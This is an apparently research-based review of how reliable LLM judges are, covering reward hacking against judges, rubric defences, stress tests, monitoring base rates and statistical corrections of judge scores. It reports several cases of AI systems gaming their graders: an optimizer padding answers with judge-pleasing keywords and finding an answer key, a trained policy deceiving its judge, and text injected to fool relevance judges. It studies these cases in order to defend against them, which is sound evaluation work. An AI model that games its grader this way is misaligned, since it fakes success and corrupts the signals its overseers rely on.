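*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote an AI agent's prompt and kept the versions that scored well. One judge heavily weighted certain keywords, so the system added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. This raised the scores without adding anything to the explanations. In other runs, the system found the answer key and scored 100%.

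The people who tuned the judge also overfitted its prompt. They adjusted the prompt until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

The clearest measurements come from search engines. The system Clarke's team entered in TREC was a deliberate exploit, but Clarke and Dietz point out that a well-meaning team could cause the same problem by sensibly using a language model to sort its search results. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) shows how similar ranking and judging are by turning existing ranking models into judges, in some cases just by setting a cutoff on their scores.

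The reordering experiment that Dietz and colleagues describe suggests how much this could inflate scores. Clarke and Dietz report that when the same judge sorted and graded every system's results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when graded with human labels.

The judge also could no longer reliably rank the best systems. Among the top five, the judge and the human assessors ranked only 3 of the 10 pairs in the same order, which is worse than chance. With only 10 pairs and 27 human-labeled queries, the exact figure means little. The evidence for inflated scores is stronger, because a system that sorts its results by the judge's ratings is bound to do well when the same judge grades it.

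People can also attack a judge on purpose, for instance by adding text to an irrelevant document so that the judge marks it as relevant.

### Do the remedies work?

A stronger training judge helps, but it costs more to run millions of times and can't fix a bad rubric. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the reward itself harder to exploit.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a policy can exploit a rubric that never changes. If "well organized" earns credit at every training step, the policy can learn one template that satisfies it everywhere. They therefore randomly leave out some of the criteria, typically 30% to 50%, at each step. All answers to the same question are still graded on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

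An answer that is slightly better than its rivals on ten criteria keeps most of its lead when dropout removes any five of them, but an answer that leads on only one loses its whole advantage half the time. Dropout doesn't change which answers training favors on average, but it makes the signal for one-criterion shortcuts much noisier, so the policy should learn them more slowly. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

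They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. These are the reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on two sets of questions from outside the training data:

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
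| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Dropout hardly changed the best score on HealthBench-Hard, and its small improvement to the best score on ResearchQA could be luck, since each setting was run only once. The method adds almost no overhead and is probably worth using. But a developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would have a model that scored 67.5 on ResearchQA, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout.

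Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none. The researchers got better results by dropping similar criteria together, because when two near-duplicates each have a 50% chance of being dropped independently, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping criteria doesn't help with faults that the full rubric doesn't cover, since no subset of it can penalize them.

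*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method for fixing those gaps before training begins. One language model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks under the rubric. If it succeeds, and a second model confirms that the answer has a serious fault, a third revises the rubric to catch that fault. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer says Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revised rubric adds a check for that error.

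On nine sets of answer pairs with known winners, accuracy at picking the better answer was 77.1% with the revised rubrics, 74.0% with the best existing method, and 70.1% with unrevised rubrics. The improvement seems to come from the attacks, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing a bad answer. The rubrics hardly got longer, so the improvement didn't come from adding criteria.

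The evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking is weaker. The team trained three small models with the revised rubrics, and these had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods, though often by narrow margins. GPT-4.1, the judge that Liu and colleagues' policy deceived, graded all the comparisons. The advantage survived corrections for length and formatting, which rules out the simplest kinds of hacking. But the team didn't track a reference score through a long training run, where the other studies found the decline. Mistakes by the model that confirms the faults also carry over into the rubrics, and a policy in training makes far more attempts than seven rounds of attack can cover.

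The remaining option is to stop training before the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Kenton and colleagues stress that without correct answers, nobody can be sure where the peak is. In their experiment, adding a critic that argued against each solution kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, which would make it matter less exactly when training stops.

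Besides the reference judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The two likelihoods get closer as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Across four runs, this measure correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. When the policy was trained against the weak judge, the measure stopped rising midway through training, while the judge's own score showed no sign of a problem.

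Wang and colleagues gave the training logs to an AI agent that looks for suspicious changes over time. The best version's estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, although each run had only one artificial bias to find.

Early stopping can at best preserve the gains made before the peak, and it needs a measure that falls when quality falls. The reference score rose while Liu and colleagues' policy was learning to deceive. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers.

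## Which conditions make a judge reliable?

Training is an unusually hard test for a judge because it optimizes answers against the judge's scores. Without that optimization, a judge's reliability depends a lot on choices that people control. Of these, the choice of what to show the judge has the best evidence behind it.

### Showing the judge the answer

*Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold et al., 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind, uses the term "privileged information" for anything the judge sees and the graded model doesn't. It can be a worked solution, guidelines for grading a particular kind of question, search results or a written description of an image.

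On RewardBench, guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy at picking the better answer from 88.1% to 94.4%. The cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 82.1% to 88.0%, about level with Pro without guidelines. The gains were largest on a set of deliberately tricky pairs. But a model wrote most of the guidelines after seeing 20 rated answers from each category of the benchmark, and the researchers wrote the one for the tricky pairs by hand. The guidelines may have helped the judges match RewardBench's ratings without making them much better at recognizing good answers.

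The second test used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. Five people rated pairs of answers, and a single person's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the group's average. Both Gemini judges' correlations more than doubled, to above 0.55, when they were given a reference answer, guidelines and a description of the image. Most of the gain came from the reference answer. People also improved with the extra information, but by less.

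The third test is the most relevant to judging difficult work. It used 148 olympiad-level math problems, and GPT-4 Turbo could solve only about 10% of them. Experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, some of which the models had written with the help of hints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments correlated with the experts' at about 0.34 when it saw only the problem and the two solutions, and at 0.71 when it also had a human-written solution. Zhou and colleagues say this approaches the quality of expert graders. Even Gemma 2 27B, a small open model, did better with the human-written solution than any judge did without it. However, a simple program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from knowing the answer, and less from the judge's ability to follow the working.

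The researchers also checked whether the extra information reduced bias, by counting how many of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes on Vibe-Eval matched what each bias would have produced. The share matching a preference for length fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, and the share matching a preference for formatting fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. The share matching self-preference barely changed, from 43.3% to 45.5%. By our calculation, these percentages fit totals as small as 30 mistakes without the extra information and 11 with it, so they are very rough. Because the total number of mistakes fell, the number matching self-preference may well have fallen too.

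Judges can still make many mistakes when they have the right information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges with and without the source material. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of faults caught, rose from 0.19–0.22 without the source to 0.34–0.48 with it, where a perfect score is 1.

Privileged information also has to be written by someone who knows the answer, so the judge doesn't fully replace the human expert. It still saves work, because each solution is written only once, while a human grader has to read every model's answer. If an expert needs an hour to write each solution, 148 problems take 148 hours, and the solutions can be used to grade any number of models. Grading eight models by hand at ten minutes per answer would take about 197 hours, and each new model would add about 25.

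The judge is only as good as the expert's reference answer. If the reference is wrong, the judge will tend to reject right answers, and if it covers only part of the question, a model can make false claims about the rest.

### One rubric or a list of criteria?

People disagree about how to give a judge its instructions. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, tested five methods on work that experts had already graded. The simplest method puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for one score. RAND recommends it as the default and reports that it reduced the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring scale.

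That figure is easy to misread. It compares fairly capable models with weaker judges, namely GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading. The weaker judges also used the whole rubric, so the figure mostly shows the benefit of a better model. To see what splitting the rubric does, we have to compare the same model with and without it. These are the errors for four of the five models, first with the whole rubric and then with a split one:

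| Work graded | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4% → 13.6% | 11.9% → 15.5% | 12.9% → 16.7% | 13.6% → 18.0% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% → 23.5% | 10.5% → 19.6% | 14.6% → 25.1% | 13.3% → 38.7% |
| AI agents ordering DNA | 3.8% → 8.6% | 4.5% → 7.6% | 10.5% → 13.1% | 6.0% → 8.1% |
| Biology questions | 12.0% → 14.4% | 13.1% → 14.6% | 17.5% → 14.8% | 26.3% → 15.5% |

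Across the five models, the whole rubric had the lower error in 17 of 20 comparisons. The three exceptions came from the smaller models on the biology questions.

The way the researchers split the rubrics may explain this. For the essays and harmful requests, a language model broke the rubric into criteria, and an algorithm set their weights to fit artificial examples. Deciding whether a reply carries out a harmful request is close to a single judgment, and adding up nine partial scores is an indirect way to make it. For the biology questions, experts had written a separate list for each question, with up to 22 items that an answer either contains or doesn't. RAND suggests that checking one item at a time helps smaller models because they struggle to apply many criteria at once. With only 48 biology answers, the differences other than Haiku's large improvement could be due to chance.

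So the study is good evidence against having a model break up an overall judgment, but weak evidence against checklists that experts write. The models tested are also old, and none was a reasoning model.

The rule for combining the items matters too. If a judge adds up ten items, a mistake on one changes the score by a tenth. If failing any item fails the whole answer, and the judge wrongly fails each item 1% of the time, it will wrongly fail 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of good answers when the mistakes are independent. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the checklists used by judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, created too many ways for an answer to fail. The company told 11 of its 21 judges to consider whether the response as a whole showed the fault they were checking for.

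*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October guidance recommends the opposite approach, using a separate judge for each criterion, such as accuracy or tone. This is meant to avoid the halo effect, in which good formatting or polished writing raises the scores for unrelated qualities. Hosking and colleagues found something similar in human raters.

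### Do verdicts follow the rubric?

There is some evidence of a halo effect in LLM judges. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng et al., 2025) had four judges compare answers on ArenaHard. Each judge scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. This may be partly because better models are better in several ways at once. But more complete answers are often less concise, so a judge that distinguishes the two criteria should sometimes score them differently.

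The researchers also tested whether the criteria explained the overall verdict, by fitting the equation

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

and a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. If a judge always combined its five scores in the same way, there would be little error left over. The share of the variation in verdicts that neither version could explain was:

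| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics. This is plausible for the worst of them, but the test can also mark down judges that do. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the subject at hand. A judge that followed this instruction would give correctness more weight in math than in poetry, and an equation with fixed weights would leave some of that variation unexplained. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a verdict from the judge's output, which adds noise unrelated to the rubric. The result comes from one benchmark and four judges that are now old.

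None of this was visible on the leaderboard, where the criteria explained over 99% of the differences between models after the benchmark's usual conversion into ratings. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes noise, but it also makes a ranking look orderly even if the judge has been rewarding something outside the rubric.

More detailed instructions can also make a judge less lenient, and so less likely to encourage guessing, without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 10 reasoning models mark 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Prompt design rarely affected the judges' accuracy, but detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

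### Testing the judge before using it

Some checks are easy to run, such as swapping the order of the answers and repeating the same prompt several times. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calls a judge's agreement with itself over repeated runs "self-reliability", and notes that existing benchmarks don't report this figure for their human annotators. Adjusting the procedure can help a good deal. For example, Soumik's debiasing methods raised one judge's agreement with people by 11.5 points.

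A judge that gives consistent scores ten times in one afternoon may still behave differently the next week. *Smoothing Out LLM Variance*, by the data company Scale, reports that results on the same test could differ by 10% to 15% from one day to the next. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. The answers hadn't got worse, but the team needed time to establish that. Developers should therefore keep a fixed set of answers and grade it again whenever the judge may have changed.

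Other checks alter the answer being judged. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) introduce an open-source RAND tool that rewrites answers in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks, replacing Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 on one of them. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict on three of the benchmarks, averaged over the four judges. We also averaged the results for three kinds of layout change, such as extra blank lines or indentation.

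| Change to the answer | Student essays | Harmful requests | National security misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout | 43% | 56% | 78% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer, same content | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Meaning reversed | not tested | 63% | 50% |

The researchers conclude that layout changes hurt judges' performance more than paraphrasing does. That was true on two of these three benchmarks, but on the essays the judges did slightly worse on identical copies than on reformatted ones, so layout can't be the main problem there. The tool compares each verdict with the correct label, not with the judge's verdict on the original, so a judge that always gave an essay 3 when the label was 4 would fail every test despite its consistency.

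The bottom row is more worrying, because the judges gave the right verdict only half the time when a rewrite reversed the meaning of an answer about national security. Each test had only 10 to 16 items, so all these figures are rough.

The fourth benchmark uses records of AI agents at work. Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 planted violations, while the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini wrongly flagged 4 of 16 records that the researchers had corrected, while the others wrongly flagged 1 each. Llama 4 Maverick, by far the cheapest judge, had the highest average on two benchmarks and tied for first on this one. A developer can't assume that the most expensive model will be the best judge, or that a good judge on one task will be good on another.

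Google's guidance recommends using separate judges for separate criteria, repeating runs, measuring chance-corrected agreement with human experts, and using at least two different models. Large swings between runs suggest that the rubric is ambiguous, but only the comparison with experts tests whether the verdicts are right. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, another Google guide, adds that developers should test the judge on new inputs after adjusting the prompt until its verdicts match human labels.

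Using several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. That judge had an advantage because the researchers picked it using the same data, but the three models also repeated another judge's errors far more often than chance would predict.

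Combining LLM judges with a different kind of checker may catch more faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A majority vote of LLM judges caught 87% of them and a rule-based program caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A program can easily check for a missing step, while a judge is better suited to faults that no rule covers.

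Even a thorough set of tests covers only some kinds of answers, so a judge that passes them all can still fail once a policy trains on its scores.

### Why rare failures swamp an accurate judge

A judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may be nearly useless as a monitor, because the faults a monitor has to detect are much rarer. Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful, and a judge catches 95% of the harmful messages but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are right. Although the judge is 99% accurate overall, an analyst has to read about 12 flagged messages to find one that is harmful.

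The share of flags that are right is called precision. If the base rate, or share of messages that are harmful, is r, the judge catches a share c of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

precision = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

For the same judge, precision falls quickly as the fault gets rarer:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
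| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Catching more of the harmful messages would barely raise precision, which would still be about 9% if the judge caught all 100. For half its flags to be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the judge would have to cut its false alarms from 1% of harmless messages to about 0.1%.

A lenient judge can also look more accurate than it is when faults are rare. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback. The models recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time, but the researchers found all of them too ready to agree.

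### How MagicSchool cut its false alarms

MagicSchool's 21 judges each look for a different fault, such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise or a response that stops halfway. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether to change the product. The judges don't block messages, and a separate system alerts teachers in real time. Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures. A second model checked those failures and confirmed 6% of them.

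Rohlfs and colleagues changed three things:

- For most faults, the same judge now runs up to five times, and an answer reaches the analysts' main queue only if every run fails it.
- Each fault has its own choice of judge model.
- Many rubrics now tell the judge to fail an answer only when the fault is unambiguous, or when it affects most of the response.

The team tested the old and new versions of the judges on 2,482 artificial cases. The old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were right. The new ones raised 88, of which 43 (49%) were right. By our calculation, false alarms fell from 7.6% of all verdicts to 0.09%, but even at that low rate they made up about half of the flags. To check that the new judges weren't just more lenient, the team also wrote 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The new judges caught all of them, while some of the old ones missed up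 to about a quarter of theirs.

The fall in false alarms is too large to be luck, but the figures probably overstate how well the new system works. The team chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, so new cases would be a harder test. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for malformed or cut-off responses, which are some of the easiest faults to recognize. The severe failures were also deliberately obvious. Requiring every run to agree could make the judges miss subtler ones, since a judge that catches a borderline fault 90% of the time would catch it in all five independent runs only 59% of the time. Five other judges, which checked whether responses followed long sets of instructions, still raised too many flags to be usable.

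Other companies have had similar trouble. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a judge that checks database queries. The judge had wrongly flagged 148 of the 234 cases used to recalibrate it.

The right way to combine verdicts depends on which mistake is worse. MagicSchool requires every run to agree because its analysts' time is scarce and other safeguards protect students. Rohlfs and colleagues say this rule wouldn't suit a system that blocks harmful messages as they appear. For unsafe clinical actions, it may be better to investigate anything that either the judges or the rule-based program flags, and accept more false alarms. Human labels can help correct a judge's average score, but an analyst still has to read the individual flags.

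The table lists the main conditions, with the best evidence for each and what can undo it.

| Condition | Best evidence | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has a correct answer or source that the graded model lacks | Zhou and colleagues: correlation with experts on olympiad math rose from about 0.34 to 0.71 | Nobody knows the answer, or the reference is wrong or incomplete |
| The form of the rubric suits the task | Dev, Paskov and colleagues: a whole rubric beat a split one in 17 of 20 comparisons | A model breaks up an overall judgment, or a small model has to apply a long checklist all at once |
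| The verdict follows the rubric | Feuer and colleagues: criteria explained 74% of the variation in the best judge's verdicts, and as little as 9% in the worst's | Polish affects every score, or the judge rewards something outside the rubric |
| The verdict survives reordering and repeated runs | Soumik: position bias was at most 0.04 in all five judges | The judge model changes, or a bias is the same in every run |
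| The judge passes stress tests on the task itself | Dev, Sloan and colleagues: none of the judges was reliable on all four benchmarks | The tests are too small, or training produces answers unlike those in the tests |
| False alarms are rare compared with real faults | Rohlfs and colleagues: precision rose from 0.6% to 49% | The fault becomes rarer, or stricter rules for flagging hide subtle cases |

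## Can human labels correct a judge's scores?

If people label some of the answers that a judge has graded, a developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the average score it gives. That is enough for a leaderboard, which only needs averages, but it can't correct the reward for a particular answer in training because it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

### The basic correction

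The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails. False rejections lower sensitivity, and false acceptances lower specificity.

As an invented example, take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and a model, A, that gives 600 good answers and 400 bad ones. The judge passes 540 of the good answers and 80 of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is 0.62. The formula works backward from there:

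true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7, or 0.60.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and point out that uncorrected scores tend to be too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With our invented judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true pass rate is two-thirds, and a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 7 in its scores.

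Lee and colleagues tested the formula on six older models from Chatbot Arena, with human votes as the truth and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used the votes on a random 10% of the comparisons to estimate the judge's error rates for each model. The correction brought the average error in the win rates close to zero, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

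The intervals are wide partly because the formula divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. A small J magnifies every error in the other numbers, including those from estimating sensitivity and specificity on a small sample.

### Why one correction doesn't fit every model

A second invented model, B, gives good answers only half the time, and its mistakes are more persuasive. The judge's sensitivity is still 0.9, but its specificity on B's answers is 0.6, so it passes 450 of B's 500 good answers and 200 of B's 500 bad ones.

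| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 0.60 | 0.50 |

B is worse but ranks first, and the shared correction widens its lead from 3 points to 4. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by J. A shared correction therefore can't change a ranking if the judge is better than chance. To fix the ranking, the developer has to estimate the error rates separately for each model. A model like B is plausible, because training on human approval made wrong answers harder for people to catch in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

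Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final choice, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. These are Gemma's leads over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

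| | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |

In biology, the judge passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was actually 77%. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of this error, but J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, and the confidence interval for the lead ran from −64 to +53 points.

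Fiedler also derives the size of the error from borrowed rates:

error = [true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / J

Each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed rate, and J is the borrowed value. For model B, this gives −0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8) / 0.7, or about 0.14, which is the gap between 0.64 and 0.50.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models before sharing a correction. But the check needs labels for every model, which brings back much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. In math, the difference in J wasn't statistically significant, yet the shared correction made Qwen look like the clear winner when the result was nearly a tie.

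A judge that is equally wrong about every model can still compare them well, as in the dispute over search results. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by about 39 points, but its raw scores gave Gemma a lead of 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a similar example from MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. A simulated judge that was right 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B was right 79% of the time, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models.

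Researchers don't always have labels for every group they want to compare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, applied the basic correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers. The labeled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The correction therefore assumed that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs as for the labeled ones, which the paper describes as plausible but untested.

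### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It has four steps:

1. The judge scores all of a model's answers.
2. People label a random sample of the same answers.
3. The developer calculates how far the human labels differ, on average, from the judge's scores on that sample.
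4. The developer adds this difference to the judge's overall average.

In symbols,

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 65% of model B's 10,000 answers, and people label 200 of them. Of those 200, the judge passes 134, or 67%, and the people pass 104, or 52%. The people's pass rate is 15 points lower, so PPI subtracts 15 points from the judge's 65% and estimates 50%. The human labels alone would give 52%, because the sample happened to contain slightly too many answers that the judge passes. PPI uses the judge's scores to correct some of that sampling error.

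*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, under its sampling assumptions, the estimate is unbiased for any sample size. Its precision depends mainly on how much the difference between the human label and the judge's score varies across answers. By our calculation, if the judge has scored a very large number of answers, 100 human labels with PPI give the same precision as about 172 human labels alone for model A, but only 110 for model B.

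A refinement called PPI++ uses the data to estimate how much weight to give the judge's scores, usually between 0 and 1. If the judge is useless, the weight is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. With the best weight, 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores would give the same precision as about 200 human labels alone for model A and 138 for model B.

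On Fiedler's questions, PPI++ used as many labels as the shared correction and estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points in math and +14.9 in biology. The biology estimate has the right sign but is about 10 points too high. Fiedler split the questions into labeled and unlabeled sets only once, so an unlucky sample may explain part of the error, especially since PPI++ gives little weight to such a weak judge.

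PPI also fails if the labels come from a different set of answers. Suppose model A faces harder questions and its true pass rate falls from 60% to 30%, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge now passes 41% of the answers. The old PPI adjustment of −2 points gives 39%, but the basic correction still gives the correct 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer the basic correction for this reason. But its advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and harder questions may well change them. Labeling a fresh random sample of answers for each model and set of questions avoids both problems but costs more.

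Very small samples of human labels remain a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that reports corrected results only when there are at least 15 human labels, partly because earlier researchers found that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few. Fifteen is still a low minimum, because for a model that is right half the time, an accuracy estimate from 15 human labels alone has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

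### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no better than the model it grades can at most double the value of each human label. The proof assumes that:

- each answer is either good or bad, and the judge either passes or fails it;
- people label a random sample of the model's answers, and their labels are correct;
- the estimate is unbiased, and the developer knows nothing about the judge's errors except what the sample shows;
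- the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The first step in the proof is that, whatever the method, one label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. PPI++ reaches this limit if the judge has scored enough answers. The second step is that, under the last assumption, ρ² is at most one-half, which makes the limit 2.

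For example, suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the judge agrees with the labels 95% of the time. The most useful such judge catches every bad answer, so all its mistakes are false rejections. It rejects 10% of the answers, and half of those are good. Every answer it passes is good, so only the rejected answers remain uncertain. The variance of the labels is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The judge's verdicts reduce this to 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or about 53% of the original variance, so each label is worth at most 1.9 labels without the judge. A judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can't do better, because at least half of its rejections would be wrong.

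In the third section's example, 500 human labels validate a judge that then grades 500,000 answers. If the judge is no better than the model it grades, the corrected score is at most as precise as one from 1,000 human labels alone. Measuring a pass rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 human labels without a judge and at least 530 with one. Each new model needs its own labels.

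The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, each label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without the judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. To save nine-tenths, it would have to make no more than one-fifth as many. These savings are best cases. Our invented judge makes about a third as many mistakes as model A, but it only doubles the value of each label.

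In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, each label was worth less than two labels used without the judge, for all six models. On MMLU, the value exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, raising the value slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate.

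Those models are old, but Lee and colleagues provide newer evidence. They worked out when the basic correction is more precise than averaging the human labels. By our calculation, with unlimited judged answers, the correction is more precise exactly when ρ² is above one-half, which is also when PPI++ can more than double the value of a label. None of their seven judges reached that threshold on Chatbot Arena comparisons, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

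So the limit applies when grading an answer is about as hard as producing it, which is likely for a new model that outperforms every available judge. But a judge with a reliable reference answer, like those in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, can be much better at grading a problem than at solving it. Developers can also target their labeling at particular kinds of questions, but when Dorner and colleagues treated MMLU's 57 subjects separately, GPT-4's judgments of a stronger model at most doubled the value of a label in any subject.

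### Modeling a judge's biases

These corrections estimate how wrong a judge's average is without explaining why. The statistical model in *Skewed Score* is designed to separate the causes. Dubois and colleagues treat each grade as the result of an underlying score, which in a simple version is

underlying score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × (grader × model)

Here the grader is a person or a judge, and the model is the one that wrote the answer. β₁ measures whether the judge is more lenient than people, β₂ measures which model is better, and β₃ measures whether the judge favors one model more than people do. In our example, β₃ would show the judge's excess leniency toward B. Analysts can add terms for length or particular questions. Estimated cutoffs turn the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10.

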